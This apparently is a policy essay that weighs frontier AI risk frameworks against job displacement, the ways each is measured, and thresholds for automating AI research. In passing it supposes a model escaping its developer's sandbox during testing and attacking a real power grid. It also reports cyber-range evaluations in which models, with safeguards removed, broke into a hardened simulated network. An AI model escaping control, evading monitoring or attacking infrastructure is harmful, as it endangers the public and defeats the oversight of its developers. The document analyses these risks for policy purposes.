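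All three companies had access to much the same research and were building similar models, so they differed mostly in their judgement of how much evidence a company needs before it sets a threshold, and whether testing a model is the best way to deal with a particular danger. The EU code reduces these differences by requiring the companies that sign it to assess the same four risks. They can still set different levels and reach different conclusions about which are acceptable.

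### An attack on a power grid

Suppose a small criminal group gives a frontier model a single instruction to shut down a regional power grid and demand a ransom. The model finds unknown flaws in the grid's control software, breaks in and damages equipment. Millions of people lose power for ten days in winter, and 300 of them die. The economic cost is $40 billion, mostly in lost business, and property damage is $600 million.

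Most of OpenAI's criteria are easy to apply. The attack is plausible, since it is clear how the model could cause the harm and OpenAI has already found that Astra can exploit well-protected systems. Researchers can measure the ability by letting a model attack a simulated network. The harm is also instantaneous, because people lose power as soon as the attack succeeds.

Whether the attack is net new depends on the attacker. In 2015, hackers linked to Russia cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine for several hours, so a state did not need frontier AI to attack a grid. But a small group without specialist skills could hardly have carried out a much larger attack with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI considers the type of attacker, the scale and the cost, so this attack counts as net new.

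The attack does not meet OpenAI's bar for severity, because it causes 300 deaths rather than thousands and $40 billion in damage rather than hundreds of billions. But the criteria apply to capabilities rather than individual attacks, and a capability is severe enough if it could plausibly cause harm on that scale. A model that can shut down a regional grid might also be able to shut down a national one for longer, so OpenAI would still have to prepare for it.

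The scenario is a catastrophic risk under SB 53 because a single incident causes 300 deaths, above the threshold of 50, and the model acts without meaningful human oversight after its one instruction. If nobody had died or been seriously injured, it probably would not qualify, because the $600 million in property damage is less than the required $1 billion and the lost business may not count.

The result might also change if the criminals chose the targets, checked the model's work and approved every step. The model would then be acting under meaningful human oversight, so the attack might fall outside the definition even though the same 300 people died. It would be unclear whether the developer had to address this kind of attack in its safety framework. This is a serious gap, since skilled criminals who supervise a model could do more damage than a model working alone.

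The EU code covers both versions of the attack. Its definition of cyber offence includes making attacks much easier for malicious actors, or much more damaging, and it names critical infrastructure as a possible target. The definition doesn't depend on the amount of human involvement or the exact number of deaths. A developer would have to assess the risk before releasing the model, but would have more discretion than under a numerical test to decide how much risk was acceptable.

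In a third version, which involves no criminals, the model escapes while its developer is testing it on a simulated grid, and it attacks a real one. The incident now also involves loss of control, one of the EU's four fixed risks. SB 53 covers it because the model has evaded its developer's control. OpenAI's framework covers it as a cybersecurity risk, because OpenAI warns that a model able to get around sandboxes and monitoring could weaken the company's defences against every other risk it tracks.

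## Why job displacement is kept apart from frontier risk

The plans for the 2023 Bletchley summit contain the clearest official statement of the separation. In them, the UK government defined AI safety broadly as preventing and mitigating harms from AI, including economic harms. It then limited the summit to a small set of harms most likely to arise at the frontier, which it grouped into misuse and loss of control. It listed "the potential for mass automation" among the wider risks to society, along with misinformation, bias and discrimination. It did not want to minimise these risks, but thought existing international processes and national institutions could best deal with them.

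The government gave several reasons for leaving the wider risks off the summit's agenda. Those risks came from AI "both at the frontier and not", so they were not specific to the models the summit was about. The government did not want to duplicate work on AI already under way at the OECD, the Council of Europe and other international bodies. It also wanted a small, focused discussion, with about 100 participants over two days. None of these reasons concerns the size of the harm, so a government could believe that automation would hurt more people than cyberattacks and still leave it off such an agenda.

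A few days before the summit, Caetano and Simpson-Young (2023) interpreted the plans in the same way in *Gradient Institute policy recommendations for the AI Safety Summit*. They listed job losses among the risks explicitly out of scope, though the government's own phrase, "mass automation", was broader. They described the risks in scope as largely specific to frontier models, and said these "happen to be" threats to public safety.

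### Unemployment under the tests for frontier risk

OpenAI's five criteria and the American states' definition of catastrophic risk do not mention unemployment. Applying them to unemployment therefore takes some interpretation, and OpenAI or a court might reach a different conclusion.

Suppose that over four years American employers use AI to eliminate two million jobs, a little over 1% of the country's total. Each worker earned $60,000 a year and is out of work for two years. The lost wages are:

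2,000,000 × $60,000 × 2 = $240 billion

OpenAI counts hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage as severe harm. Unemployment can cause losses that large, but lost wages may not be damage in OpenAI's sense. When a cyberattack destroys a factory's equipment, hardly anyone gains what the factory loses, whereas an employer that replaces a worker with AI saves the worker's wages, minus the cost of the AI, and may pass some of the saving on to customers. The economy as a whole could come out ahead while two million households became much poorer. Whether that would count as severe harm depends on whether OpenAI means the victims' losses or the net loss to society, which it doesn't specify.

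Job displacement is a plausible harm, because a capable model could easily lead employers to cut staff, but it is harder to measure in advance. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that tests of AI systems on real work tasks may not reliably predict what happens to jobs and wages.

It is doubtful that job displacement is novel, because employers were replacing workers with machines long before 2021, the year OpenAI uses for comparison. But OpenAI also considers scale and cost, and the software of 2021 could not do most of a paralegal's work at any price, so job losses among paralegals might count as net new, unlike those among cashiers replaced by self-service tills. The criterion also refers to a "threat actor", and there isn't one in this example.

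The last criterion requires a harm to be instantaneous or irremediable. Each dismissal affects the worker immediately, but two million dismissals spread over four years are not an instantaneous disaster. They are also not clearly irremediable, because benefits can replace part of the lost income and many of the workers will eventually find other jobs.

Unemployment fails the state laws' test, which requires a single incident. Even a sudden mass layoff would not qualify, because wages are not property and a lawful dismissal is not one of the three kinds of behaviour that the laws cover. This would be true even if the lost wages were above the laws' $1 billion threshold. For example, if a bank used AI to replace 30,000 people on one day, they would lose $1.8 billion in annual wages. In its governance framework, OpenAI paraphrases the threshold as $1 billion of "property damages or losses".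 Someone might stretch that wording to include lost income, but it still requires a single incident.

The EU's code of practice could more easily cover unemployment, but a developer would have to decide whether mass job losses are specific to the most advanced models.

### Harm without an accident or an attack

An insurer that replaces its claims handlers with AI is using the product as advertised, and the law allows it. By contrast, a terrorist who gets a model's help with a biological weapon is using it in a way its developer forbids, and a model that escapes human control is not working as its developer intended.

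*Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) distinguishes accidents, misuse and structural risks. In an accident, an AI system behaves in a way that nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misinterprets its surroundings and crashes. In misuse, a person uses AI unethically, often with malicious intent. A structural risk arises when a technology changes people's incentives or the conditions in which they compete. One of the paper's examples is labour displacement. If AI made it increasingly attractive to spend money on machines instead of workers, people could lose their jobs without any accident or obvious misuse.

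Zwetsloot and Dafoe treat a risk as structural when the danger would not be much smaller if one person or organisation behaved differently. Suppose five insurers each employ 1,000 claims handlers, and a model can do the same work for a quarter of the cost. If only one insurer keeps its staff, it has to charge more than its rivals and loses customers, so many of its handlers eventually lose their jobs anyway. Persuading one insurer not to replace its staff would therefore make little difference to the total number of jobs lost, whereas stopping a terrorist can prevent an attack. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare structural risks to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set off the slide.

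Six years later, a Google DeepMind paper co-authored by Dafoe used a similar division to limit its scope. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) distinguishes misuse, misalignment (when an AI system knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent), mistakes and structural risks. It concentrates on the first two. It leaves out structural risks because each one often needs its own approach, and because a developer can do much less about problems that require new norms or institutions.

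This is a sensible limit for a company's technical research but a much weaker excuse for a government, since creating norms and institutions is a large part of what governments do.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe introduced the idea of structural risk to widen the discussion. They warned that a policy concerned only with accidents and misuse would consider too few problems and too few solutions. They also showed that structural pressures can cause accidents. The Uber self-driving car that killed someone in 2018 had detected the victim early enough to prevent the crash by emergency braking. But engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look worse than its competitors. Competition between AI companies could lead to similar decisions about safeguards against cyberattacks. If having structural causes were enough to exclude a harm from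 frontier risk, some of the risks discussed at Bletchley would be excluded too.

Lawful use can also do great damage. Leaded petrol worked as intended and was legal for decades while it poisoned people. The difference between lawful use and misuse still matters when choosing a response, because a developer can't prevent job losses by blocking malicious customers or correcting faults. But it is not a reason to consider the losses less serious.

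### Dependence on adoption

One person with a dangerous model might be enough to cause a disaster, whereas mass unemployment requires decisions by thousands of employers, who don't all choose alike. Bengio and colleagues report that more than half of working-age people in the United Arab Emirates and Singapore use AI, compared with less than 10% in many poorer countries. In the United States, reported use ranged from 18% in the information sector to 1.4% in construction and agriculture. American companies in every industry can largely buy the same models, so model capability alone doesn't explain the difference.

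Even when two employers adopt the same model, the effect on jobs depends on demand:

Workers needed = total output ÷ output per worker

Suppose a translation agency has 10 translators, and a model doubles the amount each can translate. If lower prices increase the amount the agency sells by 20%, it needs 10 × 1.2 ÷ 2 = 6 translators. If they increase it by 140%, it needs 10 × 2.4 ÷ 2 = 12. The model is equally capable in both cases, so testing it could not show whether the agency would dismiss four people or hire two. The result of a test of whether a model can guide a novice through making a virus is much more closely related to the harm, though it leaves some uncertainty about what would happen in the real world.

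The best argument that unemployment is not specific to frontier AI is that many employers don't need a frontier model to automate work. A company can automate its invoices with a cheap, ordinary model, which will keep doing the work after better models come out. It doesn't need a model that can find unknown flaws in well-protected software. Rules limited to frontier models would therefore miss much of this automation, and extending them to every model used at work would affect far more than a handful of developers.

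The argument weakens as the frontier advances. New frontier models can automate jobs that older models could not, and cheaper models often match them within months. Cyberattacks follow a similar pattern, yet governments treat them as a frontier risk because the leading models gain the dangerous ability first.

The case for separating job losses from frontier risk also depends on how much work AI can do. According to Bengio and colleagues, some economists argue that wages and employment could fall significantly if AI surpassed people at nearly all tasks. The first models able to do that would be frontier models by any definition. The fact that job losses depend on adoption is therefore a better reason to separate the automation of invoices from frontier risk than to separate the automation of almost all work.

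Governments also cannot rely on slow adoption. Bengio and colleagues found that general-purpose AI had spread faster in the United States than the personal computer or the internet did.

### Time to respond

A new virus could spread around the world before anyone had a vaccine, whereas job losses usually build up over years, so a government can follow employment figures and change its policies as it learns more. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) describes the current harm from risks of this kind as limited, with effects that accumulate over time. In October, Blake (2026) reported in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* that AI had not yet caused widespread unemployment.

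History partly supports this argument. Bengio and colleagues note that earlier periods of automation caused significant hardship for displaced workers, but that real wages rose strongly for many workers in the longer term. Those gains came too late for some older workers.

A slow harm can also be hard to reverse, as with climate change. Suppose law firms stop hiring trainees for ten years because AI can do the routine work. There may be no mass layoff. If the firms then find that they need more experienced lawyers, they can start hiring trainees again, but it will take another ten years to produce lawyers with ten years' experience.

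Bengio and colleagues warn that evidence about the labour market is likely to emerge slowly, which makes it difficult to decide when to respond to gradual change. A government that acts on an early forecast might discourage useful technology to prevent job losses that would never have happened. If it waits for clear evidence, many workers may already have spent their savings or let their skills go out of date.

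The losses might not be gradual. OpenAI's April 2026 policy paper, *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, argued that minor policy changes would not be enough if superintelligence affected jobs, taxes, cyber defence and biosecurity at the same time, according to *OpenAI Warns AI Could Hit Jobs, Taxes, and Society All at Once* (Harvey, 2026). Shah and colleagues think it plausible that AI will speed up AI research so much that people have very little time to react. They do not expect capabilities to jump without increases in computing power or research effort, but those increases could happen quickly. If the two million job losses in the earlier example took one year instead of four, governments would have much less time to adjust.

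A government that leaves unemployment out of frontier policy because there is still time to prepare should be able to show what preparations it is making elsewhere. Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* (2026) argues that uncertainty about the speed and size of job losses does not excuse failing to help workers now. In the United States, Senate Democrats introduced the Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act on 23 October 2026, almost three years after Bletchley, but they were in the minority and could not pass it alone.

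### Safeguards, benefits and taxes

Developers reduce frontier risks partly by training models to refuse dangerous requests, limiting some abilities to approved users, protecting models against theft and monitoring how people use them. These measures have no obvious equivalent for unemployment, because a request to summarise a contract may look the same whether it comes from a lawyer or from a company that has dismissed its lawyer.

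Refusing such requests would also prevent much useful work. Bengio and colleagues point out that gains in productivity and risks to workers often come from the same applications of AI. Benefits and risks are easier to separate in biology, at least in principle, because a model can explain how vaccines work and still refuse to help someone make a virus more contagious.

OpenAI (2026) treats frontier safety and job displacement separately in its public policy agenda. On frontier safety, it supports government tests of the most capable models, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. For workers, it supports training and is considering more ambitious measures, including tax changes, public wealth funds and benefits that people keep when they change jobs. CADE's *OpenAI outlines policy proposals on economic and safety impacts of advanced AI* reports that OpenAI's April paper also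 put its economic and safety proposals in separate parts, although it listed job displacement alongside misuse and reduced human oversight as a risk of advanced AI.

Much of this help reaches workers after they have lost their jobs. Under the Senate Democrats' bill, unemployment benefits could last 52 weeks once the unemployment rate reached 8.5%, compared with the current standard of up to 26 weeks, as Blake explains. Because the extension would depend on the unemployment rate and not its cause, nobody would have to prove whether a frontier model, an older model or a recession had led to a worker's job loss. *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era* (Litan, 2026) proposes a new kind of insurance for workers affected by AI. Money is a reasonable, if incomplete, remedy for lost wages, but it cannot bring back people who die in an epidemic, so frontier rules concentrate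 on prevention.

But the two sets of remedies overlap. Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) divides policies for workers into "brakes, steers, buffers, and shifts". Brakes and steers slow or redirect the use of AI, so they can take effect before workers lose their jobs. Bengio and colleagues describe similar proposals to pace the introduction of AI or to develop systems that create new tasks for people. Conversely, some protections against frontier risks don't restrict a model. Shah and colleagues suggest using AI to repair security flaws in critical infrastructure quickly, so that an attack would do less damage even if someone got access to a dangerous model.

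Slowing automation one model at a time would still be hard. Bengio and colleagues say it is often difficult to predict whether a particular system will replace workers, help them or create new work. A government could require a developer to delay a model that was too good at hacking, but it would have much more trouble deciding how good at accounting a model must be to justify a delay.

The usual remedies for job losses may also be too weak. Monroe (2026) argues in *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* that sweeping job losses would require policies beyond unemployment insurance. Retraining is a common proposal, but Bengio and colleagues report that studies of its effectiveness have had mixed results.

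Another weakness is that a trigger designed for a severe recession can easily miss a slow loss of jobs concentrated in a few occupations. If unemployment started at 4.5% and all two million workers in the earlier example were out of work at once, it would rise to about 5.7%. That is well below the 8.5% required for the full 52 weeks of benefits under the Senate bill. Even if the workers got all 52 weeks, the benefits would run out halfway through their two years without work.

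The difference in remedies is a good reason to write separate rules, but it does not mean that rules for workers already exist or will be enough.

### Who is responsible

It makes sense to handle job displacement separately from frontier risk because the two problems need different expertise. Labour ministries, tax authorities and central banks already have the staff, statistics and legal powers to deal with unemployment. An institute that tests models for dangerous capabilities needs virologists and security researchers, who may know little about unemployment benefits.

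Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) did not cover AI's effects on labour in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, because they understood the governor's request to be mainly about frontier models. They left the subject for further work with experts from other fields, although they cited a survey of 1,500 Californians that had found concern about jobs and the economy.

Unemployment is also more of a national responsibility than an epidemic is, because each country sets its own taxes and benefits, while a virus can cross a border whatever the government on the other side does. But automation can also destroy jobs abroad, and national institutions can't fully deal with that on their own. If an American bank replaces a call centre in Manila with AI, the Philippine government may have to support the workers, although it has little power over the bank or the model's developer. Bengio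 and colleagues warn that AI could make companies less likely to move services abroad, which might close off a path that poorer countries have used to develop.

Some institutions may have the right powers but lack the information to use them in time. Official employment figures show what employers have already done. AI companies can see what their next models can do before release, and government institutes that test unreleased models may learn some of this. A labour ministry would benefit from the same information, even if it had no part in deciding whether a model was safe to release.

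Leaving a problem to an existing institution also doesn't guarantee that the institution will act. For example, the British government referred mass automation to a white paper that made no regulatory changes.

The International AI Safety Report, which grew out of the Bletchley summit, covers job losses and frontier risk together. For the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues narrowed the scope to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which the 2025 edition had covered, but kept the labour market. They put it under systemic risks, by which they mean the effects of widespread use. The EU uses the term differently. The report doesn't recommend policies, so it is compatible with separate rules and institutions for the two subjects. It shows that researchers can study job losses alongside cyberattacks and biological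 weapons without treating them as the same kind of problem.

### Keeping frontier rules narrow

Strict rules are easier to justify when they apply to a few companies and a few extreme dangers. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) argues on OpenAI's behalf that mandatory frontier rules should cover only the few well-resourced laboratories developing the most capable systems. The Center for Data Innovation warns that including too many models would blur the distinction between frontier models and other capable AI. It also wants frontier laws to leave privacy and civil rights to laws that govern how people use AI rather than how companies build it.

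California's SB 53 would be hard to extend to unemployment. A large developer would have to explain in its safety framework how it assessed and reduced job losses, even though these depended on staffing decisions by thousands of customers in industries it might know little about. It would have to decide whether a customer's layoffs were a safety incident it had to report to the state. Officials watching for signs of a coming cyberattack would also have to read employment forecasts, and might miss an urgent warning. Legislators might also feel obliged to include smaller developers whose models could replace many workers but could not help anyone build a weapon.

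A wider agenda might have made agreement harder at Bletchley too. The United States and China could both see the danger of terrorists with biological weapons, but they would probably have found it much harder to agree on how to tax companies or support people without jobs.

These are good reasons not to impose the same duties for unemployment as for weapons, but they are less convincing if nothing else protects workers. The separate laws that the Center for Data Innovation lists cover discrimination, surveillance and the misuse of data, but not job losses. OpenAI also has an interest in limiting its legal duties, though that doesn't make Lehane's argument wrong.

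Lawmakers can avoid dilution by setting different levels of duty, as the EU code does by treating its four fixed risks more strictly than the rest. They could also require large developers to publish figures on which work tasks people use their models for, without having to predict how many jobs will disappear. OpenAI says it regularly publishes data on how workers and employers use its tools, and supports transparency measures that help policymakers understand how AI is changing work. If other large developers had to publish comparable figures, labour ministries would get some of the information they lack, and the companies' safety frameworks could stay focused on catastrophes.

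## How job losses and dangerous capabilities are measured

Researchers can measure a model's hacking ability before release by giving it a network to attack. There is no equivalent experiment for unemployment, so economists have to study employment records after companies start using AI.

### A hacking test on a simulated company

The AI Security Institute is a British government research organisation that grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce. It tests models partly on cyber ranges, simulated computer networks where a model must plan and carry out every step of an attack itself. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range called The Last Ones. The range represented a small, weakly defended company and contained a route the institute had planted for models to find. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*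 (2026) describes results from a harder range with no planted route.

Zero Energy represents the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The institute spent five months building and securing it with help from the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. A model could pass only by finding a weakness the designers had not deliberately included.

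The institute tested GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, all from OpenAI. It tested them without internet access, login details or human help, and without the safeguards that normally make them refuse or limit help with hacking. With the safeguards on, a failure could have meant that a model either lacked the ability or refused to use it. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that a setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than intended. They started roughly where an attacker would be after getting a first foothold in the network.

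| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Some news coverage compared this with the five months people had spent on the range, but they spent that time building the network, not trying to break into it.

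Both Astra models formed hypotheses about the network, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen models do in its ranges before. This behavior is relevant to OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity, which a model can reach by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. The institute concluded that its results supported OpenAI's Critical rating, particularly the claim that the models could devise new attacks.

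### How far the result can be generalised

GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve successes in twelve runs on Zero Energy are strong evidence about its success rate on that network. A model with a 78% chance of success in each run would succeed in all twelve only about 5% of the time (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05), so Astra's real success rate there is probably above 78%. But every run used the same network, so the result is much weaker evidence of how often the model could break into others.

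A second evaluation, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, used more varied targets. Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI, tested the model on 226 challenges of varying difficulty involving real systems. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of them (38%), compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, although it had succeeded in every completed run on Zero Energy.

Zero Energy had automated defences but no security staff watching for intruders, so the test could not show whether a model would escape detection on a live network. It was also smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users, which gave the models fewer ways in but also less to search. The institute plans to test a model's ability to break in from outside separately from its ability to move around once inside, which the setup error had made impossible to judge.

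The test may also underestimate the models. Thesis9 reports that the institute called its results "a floor, not a ceiling", and that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time or different instructions. When the AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview in April, the model was still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens. Mythos Preview also failed a range designed around industrial equipment, but it got stuck in the office systems it had to get through first, so the institute learned little about its ability to attack the equipment.

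Success on a dangerous capability test shows that a model can do the task under test conditions. The probability of a real attack also depends on who can use the model, whether they can get around its safeguards and how well their targets are defended.

### Scoring occupations for exposure to AI

Economists can't test a model on a copy of the labour market, so several research teams have combined a measure of each occupation's exposure to AI with records of how many people work in it (Brookings, *Research on AI and the labor market*). In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) did this with American payroll data.

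Their main exposure score comes from a method that Tyna Eloundou and colleagues published in 2024. It starts with O*NET, a US government database of the tasks that make up each occupation. For every task, a rater judges whether a language model could at least halve the time it takes without making the result worse. The task counts fully if the model could do this by itself, and counts half if the model would need extra software. In simplified form, with every task given equal weight, the score is:

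β = (A + 0.5B) ÷ N

Here A is the number of tasks a model could speed up by itself, B is the number it could speed up only with extra software, and N is the total number of tasks. If an occupation has 20 tasks, of which 8 are in A and 6 are in B, its score is (8 + 3) ÷ 20 = 0.55. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used the version in which GPT-4 rated the tasks.

A high score doesn't mean that AI will replace the workers. It doesn't even show whether any employer has used AI for the tasks.

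### Young workers in exposed occupations

ADP, the source of the payroll data, processes pay for companies that employ more than 26 million American workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed a fixed group of these companies every month from January 2021 to June 2026. The sample included between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees. The researchers sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI and compared employment in each group with its level in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

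They found no widespread loss of jobs. Total employment in the sample grew by about 6%, and even the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4%. The difference was among workers aged 22 to 25. Their employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. The study's headline figure compares these two changes:

Shortfall = 1 − 0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 19%

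Suppose exposed occupations employed 1,000 young workers in November 2022. By June 2026 they would employ 890, but they would have employed 1,100 if employment had grown as fast as in less exposed occupations. Of the 210 missing jobs, 110 disappeared and 100 were never added. The 19% figure is the 210 missing jobs as a share of 1,100, not the share of young workers who lost their jobs.

It is also not an unemployment rate, since some young people who could not get into an exposed occupation found work in another. Exposed occupations had employed about 57% of the age group, so the overall change was:

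0.57 × (−11%) + 0.43 × 10% ≈ −2%

The gap opened mainly because employers hired fewer young people. Young workers already in the most exposed occupations did not become more likely to leave or be dismissed than those in the least exposed ones. Counting only layoffs would have missed most of this change.

Older workers had no comparable gap. One possible reason is that AI is better at applying knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, which graduates bring to a first job, than at replacing judgement gained through practice. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found patterns consistent with this explanation but did not prove it. The gap has kept growing. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), the researchers' own summary, puts it at 15% in July 2025 by the same measure.

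### Other possible causes of the gap

Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their results as early indicators, not estimates of what AI caused. Exposed occupations differ from others in many ways besides exposure. They employ more graduates, for example, and more of their work can be done from home.

Adjusting for education changes the results the most. In a longer-running sample of companies, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. After the researchers accounted for the share of graduates in each occupation, the difference was 9 points and only weakly significant. It is hard to know which figure to prefer. If something other than AI hurt graduates' prospects, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, the smaller figure is more accurate. But if AI does most damage to jobs that rely on formal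 education, adjusting for education removes part of the effect the researchers are trying to measure.

Some of the fall was also a return to normal after the pandemic. Young people's employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed between 2018–2019 and the middle of 2020, then fell by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the earlier rise, which leaves about 17 that need another explanation.

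Rising interest rates don't seem to be that explanation, because accounting for them barely changed the estimate. Remote work made little difference in the ADP data, but Lambert and Schindler, who used online professional profiles and job advertisements, found that it accounted for much of the apparent link between AI and employment.

The gap is much smaller in a national survey, which is the biggest reason for caution. Between 2022 and 2024, it was 13.2 percentage points in the ADP sample but 2.2 in the American Community Survey, where the margin of error includes zero. The ADP customers in the sample are larger than average and employ more people in exposed occupations, so the 19% figure may not apply to the whole country.

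SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, reports that other researchers have found falls in the hiring of young, exposed workers in the United States and Britain, consistent with the ADP data. Young Americans have probably found it harder to enter exposed occupations since 2022, but how much of that is due to AI is still uncertain.

### Tracing a lost job to one model

The AI Security Institute could identify which OpenAI models broke into Zero Energy and which one didn't. The payroll study can't distinguish between models, because ADP's records list a worker's age, pay and job title but not the software the employer used. The exposure score for an occupation is the same at every company, even one that has never bought an AI product, and it doesn't change when a developer releases a better model.

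Comparing companies that use AI with companies that don't would help, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn that this has problems too. Companies choose whether to adopt AI, and those that do may already have been growing faster or cutting costs. Records of who uses AI are poor. A company may also stop hiring because it expects to use AI later, so jobs can be affected before the company adopts it.

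Even with perfect records, it would be hard to attribute job losses to a particular model. Suppose a bank gives its staff GPT-5 and then hires 60 graduates instead of its usual 100. Without GPT-5, the bank would probably have bought a similar model from Anthropic or Google and might have hired 61. AI as a whole is then responsible for 40 lost places, but GPT-5 is responsible for only one. OpenAI could truthfully say that its model made almost no difference, and Anthropic or Google could have said the same if the bank had chosen them instead.

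### Predicting unemployment before a release

Testing a model before release can rule out some job losses. If the model can't keep accounts reliably, an employer can't safely replace its bookkeepers with it. But if the model passes, the effect on jobs still depends on adoption and demand, as in the earlier translation agency example.

Such a forecast would also be hard to check. The institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November and knew within days whether the model had succeeded. The employment gap among young workers took more than three and a half years to reach 19%, and companies replaced their leading models many times in that period. By the time a model's effects appeared in employment data, they would be mixed with those of its successors.

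The World Internet Conference accordingly recommends that developers test for dangerous capabilities before release where the damage could be widespread and hard to reverse, and it recommends continuous monitoring where effects build up over time. Monitoring can still be fairly quick. The Stanford researchers have started a public dashboard that will update their main results every month, so governments could notice a widening gap well before it affected national unemployment figures.

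### Benchmarks of paid work

Some researchers have tried to make tests of AI more relevant to jobs by using tasks that people do for a living. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite OpenAI's GDPval, a 2025 benchmark on which AI systems matched or outperformed professionals nearly half the time. Experienced professionals wrote the tasks based on their own work, and other professionals compared the AI and human results without knowing which were which.

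A benchmark like this is much closer to a job than a multiple-choice exam is, and developers can run it before release to see which kinds of work a new model has become good at. A labour ministry could use the results to decide which occupations to watch.

The score does not translate directly into jobs, however. Suppose a report takes an analyst 100 minutes to write, and checking a model's version takes 20. If half the model's reports are good enough to use and the analyst has to rewrite the others from scratch, the average time per report is:

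20 + 0.5 × 100 = 70 minutes

The model saves 30% of the analyst's time. If 90% of its reports are good enough, the average falls to 30 minutes and the saving rises to 70%. If checking took 60 minutes, though, the less reliable model would save no time, because the average would be 110 minutes. Checking time varies between workplaces, and a benchmark score doesn't include it.

A benchmark also uses tasks that someone has already defined. An analyst may spend much of the week finding out what a client wants, getting missing information from colleagues and taking responsibility for mistakes. If a model could write every report but do none of this other work, the employer might need fewer analysts and would still need some.

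### Developers' usage data

AI companies can also see what people ask their models to do. The Anthropic Economic Index matches requests to Claude with tasks in O*NET and estimates how often people use Claude to automate each task and how often they use it for help. For example, a marketing assistant might tell Claude to write a whole press release, or write one and ask for comments.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues combined this index with the payroll data. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower in occupations whose automation score was one standard deviation higher. Using Claude for help had no significant link with young people's employment and was associated with slightly higher employment among workers over 40. These results are better evidence of a connection with AI than an exposure score alone, since they reflect what people do with a model.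 They are also hard to explain by interest rates or remote work, which would not be expected to affect occupations according to how people use Claude.

The index has important limitations. It covers only one company's users, and the first release left out requests sent through Anthropic's programming interface, which businesses use to build Claude into their own software. It relies on Claude itself to classify requests as automation or not. It also matches requests to tasks rather than workers, so a student who asks for help with a program may count towards the figures for software developers.

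The link with employment is not specific to Claude either. People in occupations that use Claude heavily probably use ChatGPT and Gemini too, so the same pattern could appear even if other companies' models accounted for most of the automation.

Developers could provide more useful evidence by letting a national statistics office match their business customers with payroll records, under strict privacy rules. Economists would then know, rather than guess, which companies were using a model, and could compare hiring at each company before and after it started. They would still have to account for why some companies adopted AI earlier than others.

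## Where labour automation becomes a frontier risk

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not list unemployment as a danger in their safety frameworks, but all three have thresholds for automating one occupation, AI research. Some researchers argue that replacing nearly all human work could also make people lose control of governments and the economy, perhaps permanently. In both cases the main worry is loss of control, which unemployment benefits would do little to prevent.

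### Thresholds for automating AI research

The table compares OpenAI's self-improvement thresholds with the current equivalents in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which also covers Google DeepMind.

| Threshold | A model reaches it if | Main response |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | It helps as much as giving every researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Strong security controls |
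| OpenAI, Critical | It fully automates AI research, either by surpassing human research scientists or by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time needed in 2024, for several months | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Anthropic | It could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation | Logs of all critical development work, alignment tests, and risk reports with outside review |
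| Google, acceleration | Its use has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past | Stronger security |
| Google, automation | It can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | Exceptional security, which Google wants the whole industry to adopt |

None of these thresholds depends on how many researchers lose their jobs. A model can reach OpenAI's High threshold, as GPT-6.2 Astra has, while every researcher stays employed and gets more done. OpenAI would not cross a threshold by dismissing half its researchers to save money.

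OpenAI gives the step from its o1 model to o3 as an example of a new generation. At the Critical level, a step of that size would take about 4 weeks instead of 20. Anthropic's doubling means two years' progress in one. If a normal year's progress were equivalent to a ninefold increase in effective compute, a year at double speed would equal an 81-fold increase (9 × 9). Making researchers twice as productive might not double the rate of progress, which also depends on things like the supply of chips.

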